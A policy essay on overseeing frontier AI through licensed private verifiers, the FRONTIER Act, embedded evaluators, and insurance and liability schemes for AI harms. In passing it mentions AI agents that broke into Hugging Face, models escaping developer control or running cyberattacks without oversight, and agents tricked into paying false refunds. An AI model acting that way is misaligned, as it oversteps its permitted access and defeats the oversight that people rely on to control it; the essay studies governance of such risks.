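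Suppose the government sets a hypothetical target that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to get a chatbot's help with fraud should succeed. One private regulator might pay people to try, and another might read samples of real conversations. Officials don't need to know which method is better, because they can run thousands of attempts of their own and count the successes. They can't do the same for a disaster that has never happened. A developer whose models had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing one would probably go decades without one, so officials would have to judge the private regulators' methods instead.

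### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary version. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would check that developers met a heightened standard of care. In return, those developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits seeking damages for harm) over customers' misuse of their models.

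Ball thought a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and took no position on the best way to check developers. Several private bodies could try different standards and tests at the same time. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

The legal protection could leave some victims without compensation. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malware that costs a hospital $50 million. The hospital can sue the criminal, if anyone finds him, but will probably collect very little. It might get nothing from a certified developer, even if the developer had left out a cheap safeguard that would have blocked the request.

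Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation. Weil describes what three states have done with it. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut passed a milder measure that spring as part of a broad AI law. It creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not defeat every claim, so the hospital could still win. Virginia has told a state commission to study the IVO model.

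### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers, so it doesn't need to offer them legal protection for joining. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, 2026. In August one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill in September and hoped to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still pending in that committee in September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026). On November 19 Lori Trahan, the lead Democratic sponsor, released a summary of her updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The terms below are those of the July bill.

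The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups. Each group in the table also has the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Threshold | Compulsory outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
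| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO of whether its framework and safeguards are good enough |

A developer could pass the yearly audit by faithfully following a weak plan. The IVO's assessment is meant to catch this, but only a handful of companies spend enough to need one.

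A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit its proposed tests and methods, and to grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that each very large developer would then hire a licensed verifier of its choice.

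The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those for models used only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get a bad finding softened before the government sees it. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

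The Secretary could then suspend the model. Ignoring a suspension order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Failing to hire a verifier, or denying it access, could cost up to $1 million a day. A year of either would cost up to $365 million, which is more than a fifth of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the top group but less than 1 per cent for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

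The verifiers couldn't start soon. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first one with spare capacity got its licence. These deadlines add up to about 18 months if the first licence is ready when the rules are due. The Under Secretary could charge developers for keeping a register of them, but the bill has no similar fee for overseeing verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an August critique, mainly criticizes that office as weak.

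The bill would also stop states from imposing new auditing duties on frontier developers, which would remove a possible fallback if federal oversight proves weak. Members of the public could report safety incidents confidentially. But a developer's own engineers may be the only people who know that a verifier has missed something, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the rules.

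### How much danger is acceptable?

Under the bill, a verifier would have to decide whether the developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It covers, for example, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without human oversight or escapes its developer's control.

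Suppose a model is likely to bring $50 billion of benefits but might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. It passes a cost-benefit test if the chance of the catastrophe is below 5 per cent. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, so one competent verifier might estimate 2 per cent and another 8 per cent. The developer has an obvious reason to hire the verifier who would pass the model.

The verifier in this example can sincerely believe its 2 per cent estimate and still have won the contract because that estimate was low. Screening verifiers for honesty or for financial ties to the industry wouldn't solve this problem, because letting the developer choose its verifier is enough to produce lenient results. It would also be hard to prove afterwards that the verifier was wrong, since a year without a catastrophe is consistent with both estimates.

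A narrower standard would give verifiers less room to differ. For example, the Under Secretary could require them to report how often a model helps with a fixed list of dangerous tasks, and let officials decide how much danger to accept. The bill allows something like this, because the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments. But the point of having several verifiers is to let them try different methods, and detailed requirements would limit that.

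### Weil's objection

Weil expects developers to shop for a lenient verifier, as banks shopped for credit ratings before 2008. A verifier that needs repeat business from developers can win it by being easy to satisfy, so competition may not improve the checking as intended. Customers won't necessarily punish developers for choosing a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on other people.

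The small number of clients would make the pressure on verifiers worse. If five developers each hire one of three licensed verifiers, at least one verifier will have a single client or none. A verifier with one client could lose all its revenue from this work by writing one unfavorable report. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed the plan for third-party reviews. A developer has less to fear from a verifier it can replace, though the endorsement doesn't show that the reviews would be weak.

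Weil also argues that a liability shield makes lenient verifiers more harmful. Suppose a filter would cost a developer $2 million and prevent $5 million of expected damage from misuse. A developer that expected to pay for the damage would buy the filter. With a shield, it has a financial reason to buy the filter only if the verifier's standard requires it. The shield therefore replaces a general incentive to reduce harm with an incentive to get certified, and the developer can choose a verifier whose certificate is easy to earn.

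How much protection the public would lose under a liability shield depends on how well lawsuits work now. Victims may struggle to show which model a criminal used, or that the developer was careless. If they would usually lose, the shield removes little protection, and certification might improve matters by adding an outside check. But a developer that expects to win in court has little reason to join a voluntary scheme in exchange for the shield. Ball's bargain is most attractive to developers when lawsuits are a serious threat, which is also when the public would lose most by giving them up.

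The FRONTIER Act avoids this by offering developers no shield, but it does protect the verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier that had assessed the model only over deaths and serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. They would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack couldn't sue the verifier, even if the verifier had deliberately ignored the danger.

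Some protection from liability makes practical sense, because a firm with a few dozen evaluators could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work if a single mistake could bankrupt it. But the bill could have capped damages at, say, several years of the verifier's fees, which would have left the verifier with something to lose without exposing it to claims it couldn't pay.

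### Can the threat of losing a licence keep verifiers honest?

Supporters of IVOs reply that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". The bill goes further and requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence if a model that the verifier passed turns out not to meet the safety standard, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This exception would give verifiers a good reason to report problems they suspect.

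Weil answers that someone in government has to recognise when a verifier has been lenient. That takes enough expertise to question the verifier's technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government could reliably provide both, he argues, it would have much less reason to hand the checking to private bodies.

This answer is strong where the verifier's work is mainly judgement, such as choosing between a 2 and an 8 per cent risk, but weaker where the verifier has run tests that others can repeat. A small team of officials could repeat a sample of those tests even if it couldn't assess every developer from scratch. In Gujarat, engineering colleges exposed false audits by remeasuring only a fifth of the readings. The government might therefore be able to supervise three verifiers well with a staff far too small to replace them.

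Revoking a licence may be too severe a penalty to use, though. If the Under Secretary revoked the licence of one of only three verifiers, its clients would need a replacement at once, and the other two might have no spare staff. The Under Secretary might therefore prefer a quiet warning. A smaller penalty, such as a fine or the loss of one assignment, would be easier to impose soon after a bad report. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but the fines in its verification section apply only to developers.

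### Evaluators who already work inside the companies

Some outside checking has begun without a law requiring it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

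OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

These terms give evaluators a real chance to report bad news. METR had already published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI still gave it access three months later. But that is only one case, and the break-in was already public, so refusing METR would have looked bad. A harder test will come when an evaluator finds something that nobody outside the company knows about. The agreed scope matters as much as the right to publish, because an evaluator can't report on systems it never sees. The companies set up these arrangements voluntarily,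 so they can presumably decline to renew them.

The White House has now asked for something similar from more companies. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The deadline came out of a meeting with the administration's AI task force and adds to an accord the companies signed in September. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

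The companies have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company will write its own, and the auditors may arrive a month before those standards exist. By the same date, the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Which safeguards each scheme has

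Evidence from other industries suggests that verifiers work better when the company they check doesn't choose them, someone else re-checks their work, and they lose something soon after making a false report. The table compares the federal bill with the arrangements developers have accepted so far.

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act (July text) | White House deadlines | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
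|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer chooses the verifier | No | No | No |
| A second party re-checks the work | When the Under Secretary orders it | None announced | None announced |
| Outsiders see the findings | Government sees the full report, the public a redacted one | No duty to publish announced | Evaluators can publish, subject to redactions |
| A lenient verifier loses something | Its licence, but victims can rarely sue | Its reputation | Its reputation |

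Ball's plan, SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot also rely on the government to approve verifiers. Weil expects developers to choose and pay their verifiers under all such schemes. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers would give each developer few to choose from, but a developer with even two options could pick the more lenient one.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to having a working re-check. It would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. But nothing requires the Under Secretary to order one, and an office short of money may use this power only after an accident. Random re-checks would deter leniency better, because a verifier would know that any of its reports might be re-checked. The bill would also require Congress's audit agency to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry, which could reveal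 a problem but not correct it.

The bill sets stricter payment rules for the yearly compliance audit than for the IVOs. A developer may not make an auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. For IVOs, the bill leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Under both approaches, auditors and IVOs can still hope that the developers they check will hire them again.

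Congress could keep verifiers from depending on the developers they check for business by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers for a few years at a time and pay them from a levy on developers. Developers would probably object to revealing their secrets to a firm they hadn't picked, although the bill already lets them impose reasonable security rules on verifiers.

Verifiers assigned by the government could still compete, as Hadfield and Clark wanted, but for assignments based on the accuracy of their work rather than for contracts from developers. To measure accuracy, officials could have a second verifier repeat some of the tests, or give each verifier a model with a planted flaw and see who finds it. A verifier that missed an obvious flaw would find it hard to attribute the miss to a difference of opinion. Planting flaws takes technical skill, so Weil is right that the government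 needs experts, but it would need far fewer than if it examined every developer itself.

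## What insurance can AI companies buy today?

Insurers have more to lose than verifiers if their checks are too lenient, but that helps only if they are willing to sell coverage. In 2026, many have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Businesses that use AI can instead buy specialist policies with limits of up to about $50 million. Developers of the largest models can't buy nearly enough insurance to pay for the worst harm they might cause.

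### Silent cover

Insurers wrote most current business policies without considering generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. A policy may still cover harm caused by this AI without mentioning it, which insurers call "silent" cover. Suppose a shop that sells cleaning products has a chatbot that tells a customer to mix bleach with ammonia. The fumes injure him and he sues. The shop's general liability policy covers injuries to customers and doesn't mention chatbots, so the insurer will probably have to pay, although it never asked whether the shop had a chatbot.

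CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) is silent and unpriced. The estimate comes from a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and others. AIUC sells cover for AI agents, so it benefits when customers worry about gaps in their old policies.

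Policies that don't mention AI are risky for customers too, because customers may not find out what is covered until a court decides. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Meta's policies left room for the insurers to argue this, and policies that don't mention AI leave room for similar arguments.

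Insurers want to end silent cover partly because they have little loss history. Tracey-Lee Kus, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said in Insurance Times that the price of cyber insurance "rests on historical claims data". For generative AI, the few known losses differ too much to give a useful average. A wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion, because insurers collect little information about how customers use AI.

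Insurers also fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose, for illustration, that an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. It expects $10 million of claims a year. If the errors are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so the insurer needs only modest reserves. If all the businesses use the same model and always fail together, expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer faces $1 billion of claims in one year out of 100 and none in the others. Reserves of $100 million would be ample if the errors were independent, but here the first year with claims would bankrupt the insurer.

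### What the exclusions remove

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. The table follows Verisk's description, as given by Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

| Exclusion | Part of the policy | Losses it removes when they arise from generative AI |
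|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

Insurers call harms such as libel "personal and advertising injury". If the shop's policy contained CG 40 47, the insurer would not pay the customer who breathed the fumes. If it contained CG 40 48 instead, the insurer would still pay him, but not a competitor that the chatbot had libelled.

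Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A defendant could therefore lose its cover because the claimant's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and most of the filings used ISO's wording. US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests by April. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites a count of 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026.

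These numbers reflect what insurers are permitted to do, so they probably overstate how many customers have lost cover so far. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, told Hinton that insurers don't necessarily apply the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use exclusions but says it has no current plans to do so. Nobody has yet compiled the state filings into a national picture of which losses American businesses can still insure.

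A table published by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, also makes the gap in coverage look wider than it is. For 14 AI risks and eight kinds of business insurance, it marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. Cyber policies still cover privacy breaches that involve AI, and employment policies still cover discrimination by AI hiring tools. The gap may still grow. Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

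### When the supplier caps its liability

A deployer that loses its cover usually can't pass the loss back to the company that made the model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the deployer paid it in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. If the shop pays $50,000 a year for its chatbot and the injured customer wins $2 million, the shop can recover at most $50,000 from its supplier. If its insurer has adopted CG 40 47, the shop must pay the other $1.95 million itself, and the customer won't receive any part the shop can't pay.

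The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights, but not against claims over injuries, discrimination or cyberattacks. Large companies say they accept these terms because they would otherwise have to do without the best models.

This arrangement puts most of the loss on the business that knows least about the model. The shop can test its chatbot or take it down, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the cap prevents any one customer from recovering much from the developer. The injured man never agreed to the cap, so he could try suing the developer directly, though he might have to prove the developer was careless.

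### Specialist policies

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold performance guarantees for AI since 2018 under the name aiSure. The insurer and the customer agree on an error rate for one use, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Munich Re has insured a mortgage-screening tool this way after evaluating it. Such a policy avoids arguments about fault, but it requires answers that someone can later mark right or wrong, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single error rate to insure.

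Armilla sells policies that cover poor performance, breaches of regulations and false statements by chatbots, up to $25 million per customer. It writes them on behalf of Chaucer and Axis Capital, two insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Testudo, which started selling cover in January 2026, insures larger companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI.

Some insurance products exclude the businesses most likely to need them. AXA XL added generative AI coverage to one of its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. A cleaning shop that rents its chatbot could not buy this coverage. An underwriter can inspect a model that its customer controls, but neither the underwriter nor the customer can inspect one rented from a developer.

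Underwriters can't just reuse their cyber questionnaires either. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cyber defence would have helped in 329 of them. She has a commercial interest in that result, and incidents that reach the news may not be typical. A high figure is still plausible, because defences such as password checks can't stop a lawyer from filing a court document with citations that a chatbot made up.

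### From audit to claim

AIUC sells insurance only to companies certified under AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents. Outside evaluators test each company's agent every quarter. Policies cover up to $50 million per customer. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops, and it wants $10 million of cover of this kind (the company, the terms and the figures are invented). The sale and a later claim might go as follows:

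1. Evaluators try to trick the agent into paying refunds that nobody is owed. They succeed too often, so the company has to limit the size of refund the agent can approve alone and then take the test again.
2. The underwriter estimates a 2 per cent chance a year of a $5 million claim, which is $100,000 of expected cost. It charges $180,000 to cover the testing, its overheads and its own uncertainty. Without the new limit on refunds, it would have put the chance at 6 per cent and the expected cost at $300,000.
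3. The evaluators return each quarter, because the company keeps updating the agent and a certificate for an old version says little about a new one.
4. In the eighth month, fraudsters find a trick that the evaluators missed, and the agent pays out $4 million of a shop's money. The shop sues the company and wins. With a deductible of $250,000, the insurer pays $3.75 million.
5. At renewal, the insurer raises the premium and adds the fraudsters' trick to its tests.

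In this example the company has a financial reason to limit refunds, and the next customer benefits from what the insurer learned. These products are too new to have much of a claims record, so it is unclear whether real policies work this well. AIUC also sells more policies if its own standard is easy to meet. The cost of claims should discourage it from making the standard too lax, so the standard deserves more trust if those who set it pay a good share of the losses. A rival might also skip the quarterly tests and undercut AIUC, as cyber insurers did to competitors that asked too many questions.

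### What Anthropic and OpenAI can insure

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share offering, on October 26. In it, the company warned prospective shareholders that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

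Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these documents, since shareholders may sue over one they omit. But brokers describe the same shortage. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models, and that they can't afford a single mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Anthropic has also promised to indemnify customers (pay for claims against them) without an upper limit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. These promises may mostly concern intellectual property, where developers commonly protect their customers. Even so, if courts found that one model's output infringed copyright, thousands of customers could seek payment at once. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports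 Anthropic's warning that its agents could lead to large claims against it, and that its contracts might not protect it.

Insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so the company paid part of it with its own money, though how much is unclear, according to EconoFact. Anthropic could absorb the settlement, which equals about 9 per cent of its $16.3 billion revenue for the first half of 2026, but it probably could not absorb a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The company has been expanding its insurance staff and advertised for a *Head of Insurance & Business Risk* to build that function "from the ground up".

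The available figures for OpenAI's insurance come from the press. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the amount of Anthropic's settlement. That figure may be too high, since *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites a second person familiar with the policy who put the amount much lower.

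Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves, either by setting aside investors' money or through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive can smooth out moderate losses and may buy some protection from outside insurers. Otherwise it has the same weakness as the coal companies' self-bonds, because the money comes from the company whose failure it is meant to cover. It also has no outside underwriter who might refuse the risk.

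### Is exclusion prudent?

It is reasonable for insurers to exclude AI from ordinary policies. AIG told regulators that generative AI is a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims over it will probably increase. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re found that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks. An insurer that covers these risks without pricing them covers them for free, and a large enough loss could leave it unable to pay claims for unrelated fires and injuries. Simon Hughes of the cyber insurer Cowbell said that the scale at which Anthropic's Mythos model can find software flaws is "beyond what anyone is capable of defending against".

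Kenneally worries about customers losing cover but still considers an exclusion rational for the insurer. Insurers similarly excluded hacking from general policies before they built a separate market for it.

This reasoning supports excluding losses that could hit thousands of customers at once, but it is a weak justification for W.R. Berkley's wording, under which an allegation of AI use is enough to exclude a claim. Exclusions also prolong the lack of knowledge that prompted them, because insurers that pay no AI claims can't learn from them.

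The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that the alarm is overdone, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will develop, as it did for cyber risks. AIUC, Testudo and others have entered the market without government help, which supports the professors' argument for ordinary business losses. It is much weaker evidence that the market will cover frontier developers, whose possible losses are thousands of times larger than the limits of the policies now on sale.

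### Four proposals for the market

CSIS fears that businesses will avoid AI they can't insure, and it proposes four remedies, starting with a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously in return for some protection from enforcement, as American pilots have done with near misses since 1976. They would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want standard incident data, even though they doubt that insurers can regulate AI. But insurers would also need to know how many businesses use each kind of system, to calculate a failure rate, and how much money each failure cost.

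CSIS also proposes that state and federal officials agree on how broad exclusions should be and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber losses from 2020. CSIS accepts that some insurers would respond by excluding AI outright. Customers would at least know before a loss that they needed to buy other coverage.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme for AI catastrophes, like the one for nuclear power. AIUC's July report outlined about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, with the government backing both. The law would need to define in advance which AI catastrophes qualify. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether the attack counted as war, with $1.4 billion at stake, and did not settle until January 2024. CSIS would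 delay the scheme until there is enough loss data to set its size. That is sensible for the lower layers, but waiting may not help much with the top one, because years of data on chatbot errors would be of little use in estimating the chance of a disaster.

The last proposal is to license IVOs and speed up work on the standards they would check against, so that underwriters could see how customers use AI. Fathom, which developed the IVO idea, sponsored the CSIS research. Still, insurers could help with one fault in the IVO bills, which let developers choose their own verifiers. An insurer that cuts its premium for a certificate loses money if the certificate is worthless. If insurers chose the verifiers, or refused discounts for certificates that failed to predict claims, lenient verifiers would lose business.

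## Should AI developers be required to carry liability insurance?

Frontier developers can't buy enough insurance today to pay for a catastrophe, and a company that a catastrophe would bankrupt has little reason to look for it. Several legal scholars therefore propose a law requiring developers to carry a stated amount of insurance. Such a mandate can't achieve much by itself, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If the law doesn't hold developers liable for some kind of harm, insurers have no reason to prevent it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, gave this warning to advisers in California who had suggested that insurance alone might make AI companies pay for the harm they do.

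### What developers owe now

An American harmed by an AI model can usually sue the developer for negligence, but has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Trout notes that in practice courts mostly compare a company's conduct with what is normal in its industry. If no frontier developer watched its test agents overnight, a victim would struggle to show that one of them was careless for not doing so.

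Product liability law would help victims more, because it makes a manufacturer pay for some defects even if it was careful. But American courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI laws.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, property damage or lost data without proving that the company was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence. The rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim, so a business whose servers were damaged by an AI agent would have to sue under other laws. The European Commission dropped a separate AI Liability Directive, according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety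 Champions* in Tech Policy Press.

Some American lawmakers want to limit developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) described an Illinois bill that would protect developers from claims over events such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, provided they published safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. Under such a law, an insurance mandate would do almost nothing about catastrophes, because the conduct for which developers were still liable would often be uninsurable. For example, California's state code, as published by Justia, lets insurers cover negligence but not a customer's wilful acts.

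### Strict liability for catastrophes

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from July that any state could adopt, would hold frontier developers strictly liable when their models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage are totalled over 12 months, so ten cyberattacks in that period that each destroyed $120 million of equipment would count. A developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model had acted on its own.

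Under the bill, if one frontier developer built on another's model, victims could collect the full damages from either, and the two companies would then divide the amount according to their part in the harm. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified copies. The bill would also cancel contracts that make a customer pay the developer's damages. The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft has a similar aim.

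Under these thresholds, victims of a $1.1 billion cyberattack would not have to prove carelessness, while victims of a $900 million attack would. The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would reduce this gap by treating frontier models as products.

Neither strict liability nor a product rule guarantees that victims get paid, because the developer may have too few assets to pay a judgment, and the catastrophe bill does not require insurance. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that wider liability would substantially raise the expense of compensating victims through insurance. This objection is strongest for common injuries, which victims' own health insurance may already cover at lower cost. It is weaker for catastrophes, where liability is mainly meant to prevent harm.

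### Insuring the whole company, every year

Weil wants insurers to judge which models are safe, a job that other proposals give to licensed verifiers. Insurers would use their own specialists or outside evaluators, and would pay if they got it wrong. The government wouldn't have to judge safety itself, but would set the minimum cover each developer must carry and check that insurers were solvent and treated customers properly. Developers would get no legal protection in return for buying the insurance.

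A policy would last a year and cover everything the developer does. Suppose a developer buys one in January. The insurer sets the premium from the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and the number of customers. If the developer starts a new frontier training run in May and wants to publish a model's weights in September, the insurer assesses it again each time and may change the price or conditions. Ordinary updates need no new assessment as long as the model's abilities stay within the range the insurer has examined. Insurers already do something similar with workplace injury policies, estimating an employer's payroll at the start of the year and correcting the premium at the end.

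Insurers would charge more when they were unsure of the risk, which Weil thinks would reward developers for openness. Suppose an insurer estimates the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim at between 1 and 5 per cent, and cautiously charges as if it were 4 per cent, or $40 million. If the developer gives evaluators better access and they narrow the range to between 1 and 2 per cent, the insurer might charge $20 million.

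Because the largest losses could be more than an insurer could pay, Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, while officials would monitor the most extreme dangers. He suggests adding the insurance mandate to the FRONTIER Act. He would consider the system to be working if a developer had to slow down because it couldn't afford the premium.

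Weil doesn't say how large the minimum should be, and the mandate's effect depends heavily on the amount. A minimum of $50 million would add little to what a developer can already buy. If Congress required $10 billion and no insurer would sell that much coverage, the mandate would amount to a ban.

### Insuring only catastrophes

Trout warns that a badly designed mandate would achieve little. One example is a "broad, shallow" mandate that requires many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Several insurers would compete for this business, and some would underprice it to gain customers and data. They would spread their effort over many small policies, wait to see what claims came in, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which wouldn't check them independently and couldn't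 share the cost of safety research among competitors.

Trout expects insurance to do the most good for rare accidents that harm outsiders, so the better mandate would cover only the few frontier AI companies and only named catastrophes. The minimum coverage would be about $2 billion or more. Insurers would need a strong credit rating and couldn't exclude critical infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, as they normally do.

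| | Weil | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Losses covered | Harms that private insurers can afford to pay for | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | For the government to decide | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure | Any insurer that meets solvency and conduct rules | Ideally one mutual, and no captives |
| Extra duties | Insurers disclose their risk assessments | Insurers might have to search for new threats |

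No insurer sells this cover today. The insurers Trout spoke to might offer a few hundred million dollars of it, and charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit per year, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. Trout expects them to refuse limits much above $500 million.

The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual and insure one another. If they didn't, it could make insurance companies provide the cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares risks the ordinary market won't take. A mutual would probably be cheaper, because it returns surpluses to its members. It could also borrow their engineers to ease insurers' shortage of expertise. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds that no single company would control the mutual's board, and that insurers are already exempt from much of American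 competition law.

A new mutual insurer would start with very little money. Suppose five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent. The mutual would collect $600 million to $1 billion a year, so one full payout would use up two to three years of premiums. Members would have to contribute capital at the start or promise to pay more after a loss.

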